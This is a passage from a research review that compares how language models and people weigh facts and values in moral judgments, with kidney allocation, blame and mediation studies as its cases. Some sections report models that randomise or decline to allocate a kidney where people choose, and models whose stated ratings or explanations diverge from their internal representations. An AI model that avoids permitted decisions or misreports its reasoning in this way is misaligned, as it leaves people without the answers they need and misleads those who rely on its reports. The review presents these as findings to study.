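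The stakes also vary more in moral cases. Yamin and colleagues assume that a missed case of diabetes is equally serious for every patient in the sample. Missed dangers to teenagers vary much more in seriousness, and a detail that makes danger more likely may also make it more serious. Letting the weights vary with the description fails, as the February paper explains, because weights that can change freely from case to case can account for any behaviour, whatever the reported beliefs. A researcher would have to group cases with similar stakes, or ask about seriousness and probability separately.

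Researchers can also fix the weights in advance. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds decisions around a chosen threshold. For example, if a precaution costs 100 and averts a loss of 500, it is worth taking only when the probability of the loss is above the threshold of 0.2. This works well for studying beliefs. But in a moral case, a researcher who tells the model how bad a missed danger is will learn whether it follows the instruction, not what weight it would have chosen.

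Experiments can also remove the uncertainty about outcomes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between exact numbers of tokens for themselves, another recipient and an environmental cause. It analysed these choices and behaviour in games with the same formula, which put both sets of estimated preferences on one scale. Few moral cases, however, have outcomes as definite as a number of tokens.

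The method can't give a meaningful estimate of i for someone who objects to reading private messages whatever the risk. A refusal to choose is also hard to interpret. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends" but excluded those answers when it ranked the models' values. A model that answers "Depends" may be missing a fact or may find the considerations evenly balanced, and excluding that answer discards cases where this distinction matters most.

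Finally, the belief may be partly moral. The Knobe effect suggests that people's answers about intention can depend on whether they disapprove of the result. A researcher who enters those answers into the formula as beliefs would then count some of the disapproval as fact. Researchers can ask a model about intention and verdict in separate conversations, which at least prevents one answer from influencing the other directly, but a person remembers the earlier question. They can put the probability question to one group of people and the verdict question to another, but then they learn only how the groups answer on average and can't recover the weights of an individual such as Karl.

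## Disagreement that remains when the facts are fixed

Researchers can also try to settle the facts before anyone judges. If a case states every fact that matters, and both judges accept them, any difference in their verdicts must come from value weights. For example, if the Dana vignette put the chance of danger at 0.3, Ruth and Karl would disagree only because of their weights.

No description can state everything, so researchers often change one fact and leave the rest of the text alone. A judge's assumptions about the unstated facts should then be the same in both versions, so they can't explain a change in the verdict. But the method fails if the changed fact also changes those assumptions. If the writer makes Dana's son eight instead of sixteen, readers will revise their guesses about what he was writing. Even when the assumptions stay fixed, two judges with the same weights can respond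 differently to the same news. If both have Ruth's weights, and so her threshold of 0.2, news that raises the chance of danger by 0.1 will reverse the verdict of the one who started at 0.15 but not of the one who started at 0.3.

Readers also have to believe the stated facts, and they often don't. Yamin and colleagues found that supplying a probability can change both a model's beliefs and how it appears to weigh different considerations.

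### Patients who differ in several ways

Dickerson and colleagues used both methods in their kidney study. Nine of their 14 pairs of patients differed in a single attribute: age (18 to 90), drinking before diagnosis (none, one or two drinks a day) or number of dependent children (none, one or two). The other five differed in more than one. They tested nine models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

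When only age or drinking differed, the models generally sided with the human majority, which favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. The models split over dependents, with GPT-4o tending to choose the patient with more, as most people did, and Claude 3.5 Haiku the patient with fewer.

Another experiment compared one-sided cases, where one patient was better on every attribute, with contested ones, where each patient had some advantage. In the one-sided cases, typically more than 90 percent of people chose the same patient, and the models chose that patient too. In several contested cases, most models preferred the patient whom most people had not chosen. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to time on the waiting list and obesity.

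Agreement on one-sided cases is weak evidence of shared values. Suppose a judge scores patient A against patient B like this:

score = (weight of age × A's advantage in age) + (weight of drinking × A's advantage in drinking)

If A is both younger and a lighter drinker, any positive weights on youth and lighter drinking favour A. If A is younger but drinks more, age favours A and drinking counts against A, so the answer depends on the ratio of the weights. Therefore, only cases where the attributes conflict can show whether two judges weigh them differently.

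In a third experiment, 289 people and the models made all 28 comparisons among eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People and models agreed on the two strongest and the two weakest candidates. Among the other four, people generally put age first, preferring a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day to a 70-year-old who had one a month. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age and preferred the 70-year-old.

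This looks like a difference in weights, but the study doesn't rule out a difference in construal. According to the instructions, the operation nearly always succeeds, and a patient who doesn't get a kidney will probably die within a year. They didn't specify how long each patient would live with the new kidney, or whether the drinker would keep drinking. Two judges who both want to save as many years of life as possible could choose different patients because their forecasts differ. Some of the contested cases did state the expected years gained, which makes those results more convincing evidence of a difference in weights.

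GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also switched to putting age first when the researchers put each comparison in a fresh conversation. The facts about the patients hadn't changed, so the original ranking can't have been a fixed feature of either model's values.

### Patients who differ only in their past behaviour

Three of the same researchers later fixed the prognosis as well. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (August 2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations, and each configuration judged every version of a case in ten separate sessions. The human answers came from an earlier study that Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) published as *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*

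In every case, two patients need the same kidney. Patient A has no harmful habit, while Patient B has smoked, drunk heavily, abused drugs or, in some versions, eaten badly. In one set of vignettes, A received the kidney because of B's habit, and respondents rate how far B is responsible for three things, from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible).

| Is B responsible for... | People | All models | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
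|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit? | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| the kidney failure? | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| not getting the kidney? | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models with reasoning gave almost the same ratings as people. The rating for not getting the kidney also fell by similar amounts, 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people, when B had given up the habit after the diagnosis instead of continuing it.

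In the other set of vignettes, the judge can give the kidney to A, give it to B or decide randomly. Here B has given up the habit, and B's doctor considers a relapse unlikely and expects B to recover as well and live as long as A. People chose A 67.6 percent of the time and B 3.2 percent. Models decided randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. Two exceptions were Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which came closest to the human pattern but chose B about a fifth of the time.

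Most models also decided randomly when the researchers replaced the kidney with a lung cancer drug or a hip replacement, although there were no human answers for comparison. The hip case differs because smoking doesn't cause the patient's arthritis but does make infection and slow healing after surgery more likely. Two models run without reasoning favoured the non-smoker more often in this case. Claude Haiku 4.5 always randomised in the kidney and lung cases but chose the non-smoker in 85 percent of hip trials, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the non-smoker in 33 percent of kidney trials and 73 percent of hip trials. These two models seem to have been influenced more by what smoking would do to the treatment than by who was to blame for the illness. Across all the models, however, the differences between the three treatments were not statistically significant.

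### What agreement about responsibility shows

A judge who favours A because of B's past first decides that B is responsible for the illness, and then that this responsibility should count against B. If people and models disagreed about who should get the kidney because they had different beliefs about B's self-control or the cause of the illness, their ratings of B's responsibility should differ too. If the ratings match but the choices don't, the disagreement must be about how much responsibility should count. This makes the study much stronger evidence of a value difference than a gap between verdicts alone would be.

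However, the ratings matched most closely in the vignettes that didn't ask anyone to allocate a kidney. In the allocation vignettes, models gave lower average ratings than people for responsibility for the kidney failure (3.89 against 5.17, now on a scale from 1 to 7) and for B's fault in not getting the kidney (2.90 against 4.84). Taken alone, those averages suggest that models randomised partly because they held B less responsible.

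The averages combine versions in which B knew about the risk with versions in which B didn't. This difference strongly affected the models' ratings, so the table separates them by whether B knew. The figures for people are averages over all versions, but they varied little, as the second column shows.

| Statement about B | People's average | Largest difference between versions, people | Models, B knew the risk | Models, B had no way to know |
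|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit | 5.95 | 0.03 | 6.38 | 3.87 |
| Responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 0.41 | 5.07 | 2.08 |
| At fault for not getting the kidney | 4.84 | 0.61 | 3.82 | 1.45 |
| Unfair to decide by B's habit | 3.90 | 0.14 | 5.30 | 6.21 |

When B knew the risk, models held B about as responsible for the kidney failure as people did, and more responsible for the habit. Yet they chose A in only 24.2 percent of trials. Models and people agree here about B's responsibility within the allocation task itself, so the argument for a value difference still holds. Their ratings also differ on fault and unfairness, as we would expect if their values differed.

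People may still have construed the prognosis differently. The vignette gives only a doctor's opinion that a relapse is unlikely. Someone who thinks that smokers usually start again may have chosen A because they expected the kidney to last longer in A. If the models accepted the doctor's prognosis and people didn't, some of the gap would come from construal. The wording may have encouraged such doubts by describing the patients as identical in all relevant aspects "except" for B's habit, which implies that the habit is relevant. The published comparisons don't include anyone's estimate of how long each patient would live. People on average leaned towards calling B at fault, so what they thought B deserved probably influenced some of their choices, but the ratings can't show how many.

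### Caution learned in training

Developers train models to avoid answers that could seem biased or discriminatory, and a random draw is the least controversial way to choose between a smoker and a non-smoker. Hosseini and colleagues accept that this training may have strengthened the preference for randomising. They doubt that it explains everything, because the models also said that deciding by B's habit would be unfair, and because reasoning didn't bring their choices closer to people's. In the seven models tested both with and without reasoning, random choices rose from 81.5 percent without it to 88.0 percent with it. These reasons are not decisive, because training a model to avoid penalising smokers could also teach it to call the penalty unfair.

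A more useful test changed the wording of the third option for five of the models. They chose it in 79.3 percent of trials when it read "decide randomly", 73.5 percent when it read "flip a coin" and 59.1 percent when it read "decline to choose". If avoiding a side were the only reason for these choices, declining should have been at least as popular as flipping a coin. The drop suggests that some of the choices reflected support for equal chances. But the models still declined in most trials when given that option, leaving the kidney unassigned, so avoidance probably plays some part.

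The earlier kidney study is also evidence against the idea that models are generally reluctant to choose. Its models rarely flipped a coin when given the option for patients who differed in age, drinking or dependents. But those models were older, and they might have answered the newer vignettes differently too.

Caution learned in training may also be a value difference. How a judge acquired a value doesn't matter, since people acquire many of theirs from upbringing. If training has made a model give a patient's past almost no weight whenever it allocates care, the model and the average person weigh the same fact differently. Caution is a rival explanation only if it affects the model's answers in tests that look sensitive but not how it would allocate care elsewhere. An experiment would have to compare the two settings to tell these cases apart.

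The format of the test had a larger effect than the wording of the coin flip. In the main experiment, each model judged all the versions in one long conversation, as a human participant would. When the researchers asked every question in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. This drop suggests that earlier answers in the conversation reinforced randomising, although Hosseini and colleagues say that the long format doesn't inflate any key pattern. Random choice was still the most common answer, so using fresh conversations would shrink the gap with people but not eliminate it.

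The researchers also read the reasoning of five configurations in 450 new trials. In 279 of them, the model had rated B highly responsible and still randomised. In 97 percent of these, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in its text and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. This pattern fits a value difference well. But two of the five were GPT models, whose hidden reasoning is unavailable, so the researchers used explanations that the models wrote on request. Freedman and Toni's results show that such explanations can be wrong about what drives a choice.

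### When the patient didn't know the risk

The allocation vignettes also varied B's access to health information. In one version, both patients knew that the habit could cause kidney failure. In another, they didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people around them knew. In the third, they had no easy way to find out, and most people around them didn't know either.

People's answers were much the same in all three versions. Models' answers differed little between the versions where B knew the information and where B could have found it out, but were far more lenient when B had no access to it. Their average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08, and the share of trials in which they chose A fell from 24.2 to 7.5 percent. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models give more weight than people do to informed consent, the principle in medical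 ethics that a choice binds someone only if they understood it.

People may also have found the third version hard to believe. It is hard to imagine a community where most people don't know that drug abuse can ruin someone's health. And a person who knows that smoking damages the lungs has been warned that it is harmful, even if nobody has mentioned kidneys. Someone who reasons this way could give ignorance as much weight as the models do but see little of it in this case.

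People and models may also have understood the word "responsible" differently. When B didn't know about the risk to the kidneys, people's ratings of B's responsibility for the habit barely changed, which is consistent with rating who decided to smoke. The models' ratings fell from 6.38 to 3.87, as if they were rating whether B deserved blame. If the two groups did use different senses, the near-identical averages in the simpler vignettes are partly what Chalmers would call verbal agreement. The comparison is more reliable when B knew the risk, because someone who knowingly takes a risk is responsible in both senses.

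In three further versions, the patients had received false advice that the habit was safe for their kidneys. The models treated B nearly as leniently as when B had no access to information. It made little difference whether the advice came from a person, an AI agent or an unnamed third party. There are no human answers for these versions.

### Adding context to a dilemma

The kidney studies compared people and models mostly on which patient they chose. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer compared how far an added detail changed people's and models' verdicts. They started with 302 short dilemmas in which a person can either follow a moral rule, such as "do not kill", or break it for some benefit. With help from GPT-4o, they wrote up to three new versions of each. One spelled out good consequences of breaking the rule, one described the suffering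 that breaking it would relieve, and one replaced a stranger with a relative or friend.

They tested 22 models in November 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with extended reasoning switched off. Each model answered each version 60 times, with the question worded in three ways and the options in both orders. For the human comparison, 132 people judged 20 of the dilemmas and saw only one version of each. The researchers then calculated:

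shift = share choosing to break the rule with the added context − share choosing to break it without

The table gives the average shifts. The figures for models cover the 108 dilemmas that had all three new versions.

| Judges | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI models | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic models | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
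| Meta models | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-based models | 0.130 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| Qwen models | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek models | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

People shifted most for relationships, while each group of models shifted most for consequences. Some models differed from their group. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded more to emotion and relationships.

The order of the human shifts is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for relationships (0.05 to 0.19) overlaps heavily with the one for consequences (0.04 to 0.13). Participants were also told to go with their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family over consequences. The human and model averages also come from different sets of dilemmas, but this problem is probably minor, because consequences also produced the models' largest average shift on three of the four moral rules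 in the human survey.

Sauter and Schirmer then asked whether models that agree with people on the original dilemmas also shift on the same dilemmas as people, and concluded that they don't necessarily. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, matched the human position on only 35 percent of the 20 original cases, but its shifts correlated with people's at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. GPT-4.1 matched the human position on 50 percent, but its correlations were −0.12 and 0.15.

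These examples show that the two kinds of agreement can differ, but across all 22 models they often go together. The average of each model's three correlations correlates at about 0.6 with its agreement on the original cases. The human shifts are also noisy. The 132 people were divided among four versions, so about 33 judged each one, and the standard error of the shift on a single dilemma is about 0.12, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as the wider population does would therefore have shown an imperfect correlation.

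### Whether the added context left the facts alone

Sauter and Schirmer meant each addition to change what stands out in a dilemma but not its physical consequences. If they succeeded, different shifts would be good evidence of different value weights, but their own example raises doubts about whether they did. In the original version, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

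The version about consequences adds that killing him could prevent "further crimes by the gang". This gives readers who hadn't thought of that benefit another reason to kill him. Others may have assumed from the start that the gang would commit fewer crimes without its leader, so they would learn nothing new. People may therefore have shifted less than models because they had already assumed this benefit, even if they cared about consequences as much as the models did.

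The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas". A reader could reasonably infer that someone is hurting them or that time is running out. Suppose a reader imagines five hostages, thinks each has a 0.5 chance of dying if the leader lives, and would kill him only if that saved at least three lives on average. The expected number saved is 2.5, so she refuses. If the screams raise her estimate to 0.7, the expected number becomes 3.5 and she agrees to kill him, without any change in how she weighs the lives. Survey respondents had instructions not to infer unstated details, but they may have done so anyway.

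Sauter and Schirmer also changed the size of the shifts in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the differences between its internal activity on the original and altered dilemmas, then added that average to its activity or subtracted it as the model answered. Adding it made the shifts larger, and subtracting it made them smaller or reversed them. This shows that something inside the model tracks the added context and affects its verdicts, but not whether it is closer to a belief that the hostages are in greater danger or to a greater concern for their suffering.

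The relationship version comes closest to changing a single fact, because it only replaces the hostages with "your family". This may still change how many victims a reader imagines. But a person who would kill the leader to save family and not strangers probably isn't estimating the danger differently. Relationships shift people's judgments more than models', so this is the study's best candidate for a value difference between them, although it rests on only 20 dilemmas.

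## Measuring how much of a disagreement each source explains

If two judges agree on the facts of a case but still reach different verdicts, values are part of their disagreement, but this doesn't show how large a part. To measure each source's share, a researcher has to estimate how far apart the judges would be if they differed only in how they construed the facts, or only in how they weighted values. Researchers can ask each side about the facts directly, have each side judge the case under the other's reading of the facts, or have different people judge the facts and the values.

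### Questions on the way to a verdict

The simplest design adds intermediate questions to the request for a verdict. Suppose Dana's son finds out and is upset. The researcher also asks what Dana intended, whether she caused his distress, whether she could have foreseen it and how much it harmed him.

The *path model of blame*, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, describes when each kind of fact becomes relevant. According to the model, observers:

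1. decide whether the person caused the bad outcome;
2. decide whether the person acted intentionally;
3. if so, consider the person's reasons and whether they justify the act;
4. if not, consider whether the person had an obligation to prevent the outcome and was able to.

New information can change an observer's earlier answer and lead them to ask a different question next. Someone who thinks Dana wanted to humiliate her son will ask whether anything could justify that, while someone who thinks she never expected him to find out will ask whether she should have been more careful. A single difference in construal can therefore lead two observers to apply different values.

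The choice of verdict question also matters. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, distinguishes evaluations (an event is bad), norm judgments (an act is forbidden), wrongness judgments and blame judgments. These draw on different facts. An accident can be bad, but people rarely call one morally wrong. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" in American English, only one arguably referred to something unintentional. In another study that Malle describes, whether the thief was their mother, a classmate or a foreigner affected how bad people rated a theft, but not how wrong they rated it. If a researcher asks people how much Dana is to blame and asks a model whether her conduct was acceptable, some of the gap may come from the difference between the questions.

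### How models judge responsibility and blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (October 2026) tested 32 models on the facts that theories of blame treat as important. In one vignette, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows and chooses that building anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows, and the strike injures the workers. The judge rates how responsible each of the three is, and how much blame each deserves, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

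Two psychology experts answered questions like these about constructed vignettes and rewritten Reddit posts, in Chinese and English. The researchers kept the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched their answer on 58 percent. Most models matched the experts' ratings of responsibility more often than their ratings of blame, but were better at ranking the people in a vignette by blame than by responsibility. So some of the mismatches on blame may come from models using a different cutoff between "medium" and "high" than the experts did.

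The researchers also studied five small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity, for five facts: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. In the three strongest models, the probes for deliberate action and duty were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The probes for foreknowledge were less accurate.

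Yu and colleagues then pushed each model's internal activity towards or away from each fact. If models resemble the human theories, strengthening a fact should increase the responsibility and blame the model assigns, and weakening it should reduce them. This happened for deliberate action and duty on significantly more than half of the questions in all five models, at the two network depths where the effects were most consistent. The results for the other facts varied by model and task, and were weakest for the ability to prevent the outcome.

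This is good evidence that the models represent some of the relevant facts and that these representations affect their verdicts. But the study includes no mediation analysis, so it doesn't show how much of the models' disagreement with the experts comes from misreading the facts and how much from weighing them differently. A model that blames the soldier too much may have missed that he was following orders, or may give orders little weight as an excuse.

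A small extension could help to separate these explanations. The researchers built the vignettes, so they know the correct answer for each of the five facts. They could ask every model about these facts and select the cases where it gets all five right but still disagrees about blame. Misreading those facts couldn't explain these disagreements. The study's definition of intention would suit this test because it covers only whether the person acted deliberately, not whether they wanted the result, which should make it less exposed to the Knobe effect.

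### Mediation analysis

*Mediation analysis* uses intermediate answers to estimate how much of a disagreement comes from differences in construal. Suppose models rate Dana's worry for her son at 5 on a six-point scale and people rate it at 3. Suppose also that, within each group, every extra point of worry goes with 0.4 more points of approval. The difference in construal then accounts for 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 points of approval. If models' approval of Dana is 1.0 point higher than people's, the remaining 0.2 points may come from values, or from facts that the researcher didn't ask about.

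The calculation is less clear-cut if the groups respond to worry differently. If each point of worry adds 0.2 to people's approval and 0.6 to models' approval, the same two-point difference accounts for either 0.4 or 1.2 points, depending on which group's figure the researcher uses. The gap between 0.2 and 0.6 may also reflect different values, since it concerns how much weight each group gives the same motive.

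In Wu and Dreher's whistleblower study, the models rated the physician's hostile motives 1.07 points lower than people did, averaged over all conditions. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. At that rate, the models' lower hostility ratings would raise the physician's character rating by about 0.15 points. In most of the models, hostility was more weakly related to character, with coefficients between −0.07 and +0.01, so the same difference would raise the rating by no more than about 0.07 points. Either effect is small on a six-point scale, which helps explain how people and models could disagree about hostility and still reach similar verdicts.

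Each respondent rated motives and character together, so the data can't show which judgment came first, and Wu and Dreher don't present their results as mediation. Many of the models' ratings were also near the top of the scale, which can distort the coefficients. Gemini 2.5 Pro's duty ratings didn't vary in two of the four conditions, so the ratings within those conditions can't show how its verdict depends on duty.

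### When the verdict shapes the answers

Mediation analysis assumes that judges interpret the facts before they reach a verdict. If a judge reaches a verdict first and then adjusts their reading of the facts to fit it, the analysis attributes the disagreement to construal even though it began with values.

Karl's case shows how large the error can be. His score for Dana is 1.2 below the model's, entirely because their weights differ. Suppose Karl decides that Dana was wrong and then tells the researcher that the chance of danger was only 0.1 instead of 0.4. With the model's weights, a chance of 0.1 gives a score of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which is 1.5 below the model's own, so construal appears to explain more than the whole gap when it explains none of it.

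There is evidence that people adjust the facts in this way. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by Keith Holyoak and his colleagues in which people started with mixed views of the evidence in a complex case. As they approached a judgment, their views became more extreme and moved to support it. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) argues that people treat suffering as evidence that someone intended it, even when told otherwise. If so, people's answers about intention partly reflect their views about harm.

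The problem remains when researchers ask about the facts first, because that question can change the verdict they want to explain. In a classic study that Balagopalan and colleagues cite, jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had estimated, before deliberating, how likely it was that he had committed the act.

A better remedy is to assign construals at random, as Levine and colleagues did with Hank's motive, because the readers' verdicts can't have caused the motive in the text. But such an experiment shows only how much a given change in construal would affect verdicts. To learn how much of an existing disagreement construal explains, the researcher still has to measure how far the two sides' readings differ.

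There is also reason to doubt models' reports. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tested newer models on the whistleblowing physician case, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemma 4 12B. All five models still rated a physician who reported the fraud as less hostile and more concerned for others than people did. Because Gemma is an open model, Wu and Shi could compare its ratings with probes of its internal activity. They put both on a scale where 0 is the level for texts that state the opposite motive and 1 is the level for texts that state the motive.

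| Motive of a physician who reports the fraud to the clinic | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings and the probe results didn't clearly differ for self-interest and intent to harm, but the ratings were much higher for duty and concern for others. A mediation analysis based on the ratings could therefore overstate how generously Gemma had construed the physician. However, the probes may have missed something, because each detects only one simple pattern of activity. The result also comes from one fairly small model.

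### Exchanging readings

In a more direct design, each side gives a verdict and writes down what it took the facts to be. The researcher removes any evaluative words, such as "snooped", and any hint of the verdict from each account. Each side then judges the case again, accepting the other side's account of the facts.

The figures here are invented for illustration. The model puts the chance of danger to Dana's son at 0.4, with m = 4 and i = 1. Lena puts it at 0.1, with m = 2 and i = 1. The table gives the scores for every combination of reading and weights.

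| | Model's weights | Lena's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reading (p = 0.4) | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Lena's reading (p = 0.1) | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 |

The model's score is 1.0 and Lena's is −0.7, so the gap is 1.7. If the model adopts Lena's reading first, its score falls by 1.5 to −0.5, and adopting her weights then lowers it by another 0.2. If it adopts her weights first, its score falls by 0.8 to 0.2, and adopting her reading then lowers it by another 0.9. Construal therefore explains between 0.9 and 1.5 of the gap, and values explain between 0.2 and 0.8.

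Averaging over the two orders gives 1.2 for construal and 0.5 for values. This is a *Shapley decomposition*, named after Lloyd Shapley. He proposed dividing the gains from cooperation by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join.

The order matters because of the *interaction* between construal and values:

(0.4 − 0.1) × (4 − 2) = 0.6

Because the formula multiplies p by m, the disagreement about p has a larger effect when m is the model's weight on a missed danger than when it is Lena's, which is lower. The interaction is 0.6, which is both 1.5 minus 0.9 and 0.8 minus 0.2.

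Economists face the same problem with wage gaps. In 1973, Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately popularised a method of dividing the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics, such as education, and a part due to differences in how much employers pay for those characteristics. One version reports the interaction between the two as a third part. For Lena and the model, that version gives 0.9 for construal, 0.2 for values and 0.6 for the interaction, which add up to 1.7.

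### What a single percentage hides

The Shapley figures imply that construal explains 71 percent of the disagreement with Lena, but this percentage doesn't show whether construal and values interact. Omar puts the chance of danger at 0.16, with m = 3.5 and i = 1.5, so his score is 0.56 − 1.26 = −0.7, the same as Lena's. If he adopts the model's reading, his score rises to 0.5. If the model adopts his, its score falls to −0.2. In both orders, construal explains 1.2 of the gap and values explain 0.5, so construal again explains 71 percent of the disagreement, but this time there is no interaction.

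If new evidence brings Omar to the model's reading, his score will rise by 1.2, which matches the Shapley figure. The same evidence will raise Lena's by only 0.9, because she cares less about the danger it reveals. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of better information should therefore report the range or the interaction as well as the Shapley average.

The percentages also depend on what the researcher measures. The score is positive under the model's reading and negative under Lena's, whichever set of weights is used. If the researcher measures only the verdict ("acceptable" or "wrong"), construal explains the whole disagreement with Lena, and the difference in values affects only how strong each judgment is.

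Scores also need a common unit. Doubling Lena's m and i, to 4 and 2, changes none of her verdicts, but her score falls to −1.4, construal's share falls to 69 percent, and the interaction changes from 0.6 to −0.3. Setting i at 1 for every judge avoids this problem, but it's a convention and doesn't show that a needless intrusion matters equally to everyone.

Exchanging readings also requires judges to accept someone else's account of the facts. Lena may not believe that the chance of danger was 0.4, and Yamin and colleagues found that supplying a probability can change a model's apparent weights. The researcher can check for this by exchanging weights too. Lena's score under the model's reading should equal the model's score under Lena's weights, since both combine the same reading with the same weights. If they differ, the exchange has changed something besides the reading or the weights.

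Prompts can give a model another judge's weights by stating how bad each error is, as some of Smolin and Wilder's questions do. The model should then apply those weights without changing its belief, as *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* proposes. Exchanging weights also requires finding out the person's, which is harder. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, report that people in early studies were poor at stating the weights behind their own judgments, but people in later studies were quite good at picking out their own weights from other people's. A researcher could estimate Lena's weights from her verdicts on other cases and ask her to pick them out from several sets.

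Exchanging readings can work even for people who don't weigh trade-offs at all. If a person objects to looking at private messages whatever the risk, the researcher will find that she objects under either reading of the facts.

### The missing study

Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that fully decomposes moral disagreement between people and language models. Wu and Dreher come closest. They compare the motives that each side perceives and how those motives relate to the verdict, but they don't calculate how much of any disagreement comes from each of these two factors.

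Some newer tools sort disagreements into kinds without measuring how much each kind explains. *TruthSplit* (2026) uses language models to identify where perspectives differ in their values, definitions, assumptions or priorities, and how severe each difference is. Its category for assumptions includes both empirical and normative ones, so it mixes factual and value disagreements. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype in which a model argues with the user from an opposing set of values. The model tries to identify whether the two sides disagree about what causes what or about which moral commitments should come first. Both tools could help researchers find the disputed facts before they start measuring.

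### The Denver bullet dispute

Another way to separate the two sources is to have some people judge the facts and others judge the values. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman did this in a real dispute and described their work in 1976. Dhami and Mumpower give a detailed account.

In 1974, the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they often failed to stop a person from shooting back. Its chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said the new bullets were outlawed "dum-dums" that caused worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts. People publicly argued for or against particular bullets, which mixed the question of what a bullet would do with what the police should want it to do.

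Hammond and Adelman first asked the policy makers which effects mattered to them. The answers were how well a bullet stops someone from returning fire, how likely it is to injure that person seriously, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these effects without deciding which one the police should use. The researchers combined the ratings in a formula of this kind:

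score = (weight × stopping effectiveness) − (weight × risk of serious injury) − (weight × risk to bystanders)

With equal weights, the formula identified a bullet that was more effective than the existing one and less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it.

The method gave everyone the same facts, so any remaining dispute would have been about the weights. It didn't settle whose weights were right, and choosing equal weights is also a value judgment. The dispute may have been easier to resolve because the chosen bullet was better than the existing one on both effectiveness and injury. If it had stopped people more reliably but injured them more seriously, the city would have had to decide how much each effect mattered. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so choices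 among these bullets could reveal little about how much anyone cared about one risk compared with the other.

The same design could divide a disagreement about Dana. Suppose child-protection workers estimate the chance of danger at 0.3 and both sides accept that estimate. The model's score becomes 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 and Lena's becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The gap shrinks from 1.7 to 0.6, so 0.6 comes from values and the other 1.1 from construal. These shares depend on the workers' estimate because of the interaction. If the estimate had been 0.1, the gap due to values would have been only 0.2.

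### When people judge facts and violations differently

Balagopalan and colleagues found a problem with this division of labour. They wrote simple rules for school meals, office clothing, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group, who did not know the rule, looked at photographs or comments and said whether each feature was present. If a participant reported any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that participant. A second group read the rule, said whether each item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. For each rule, each group gave 20 judgments on each of 2,000 items.

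The factual answers implied more violations than people reported when they judged violations directly, although the two should match if judging a violation is just a matter of checking the facts. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature. Telling the first group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't remove the difference. The order of the questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since asking about the violation before or after the features made no significant difference.

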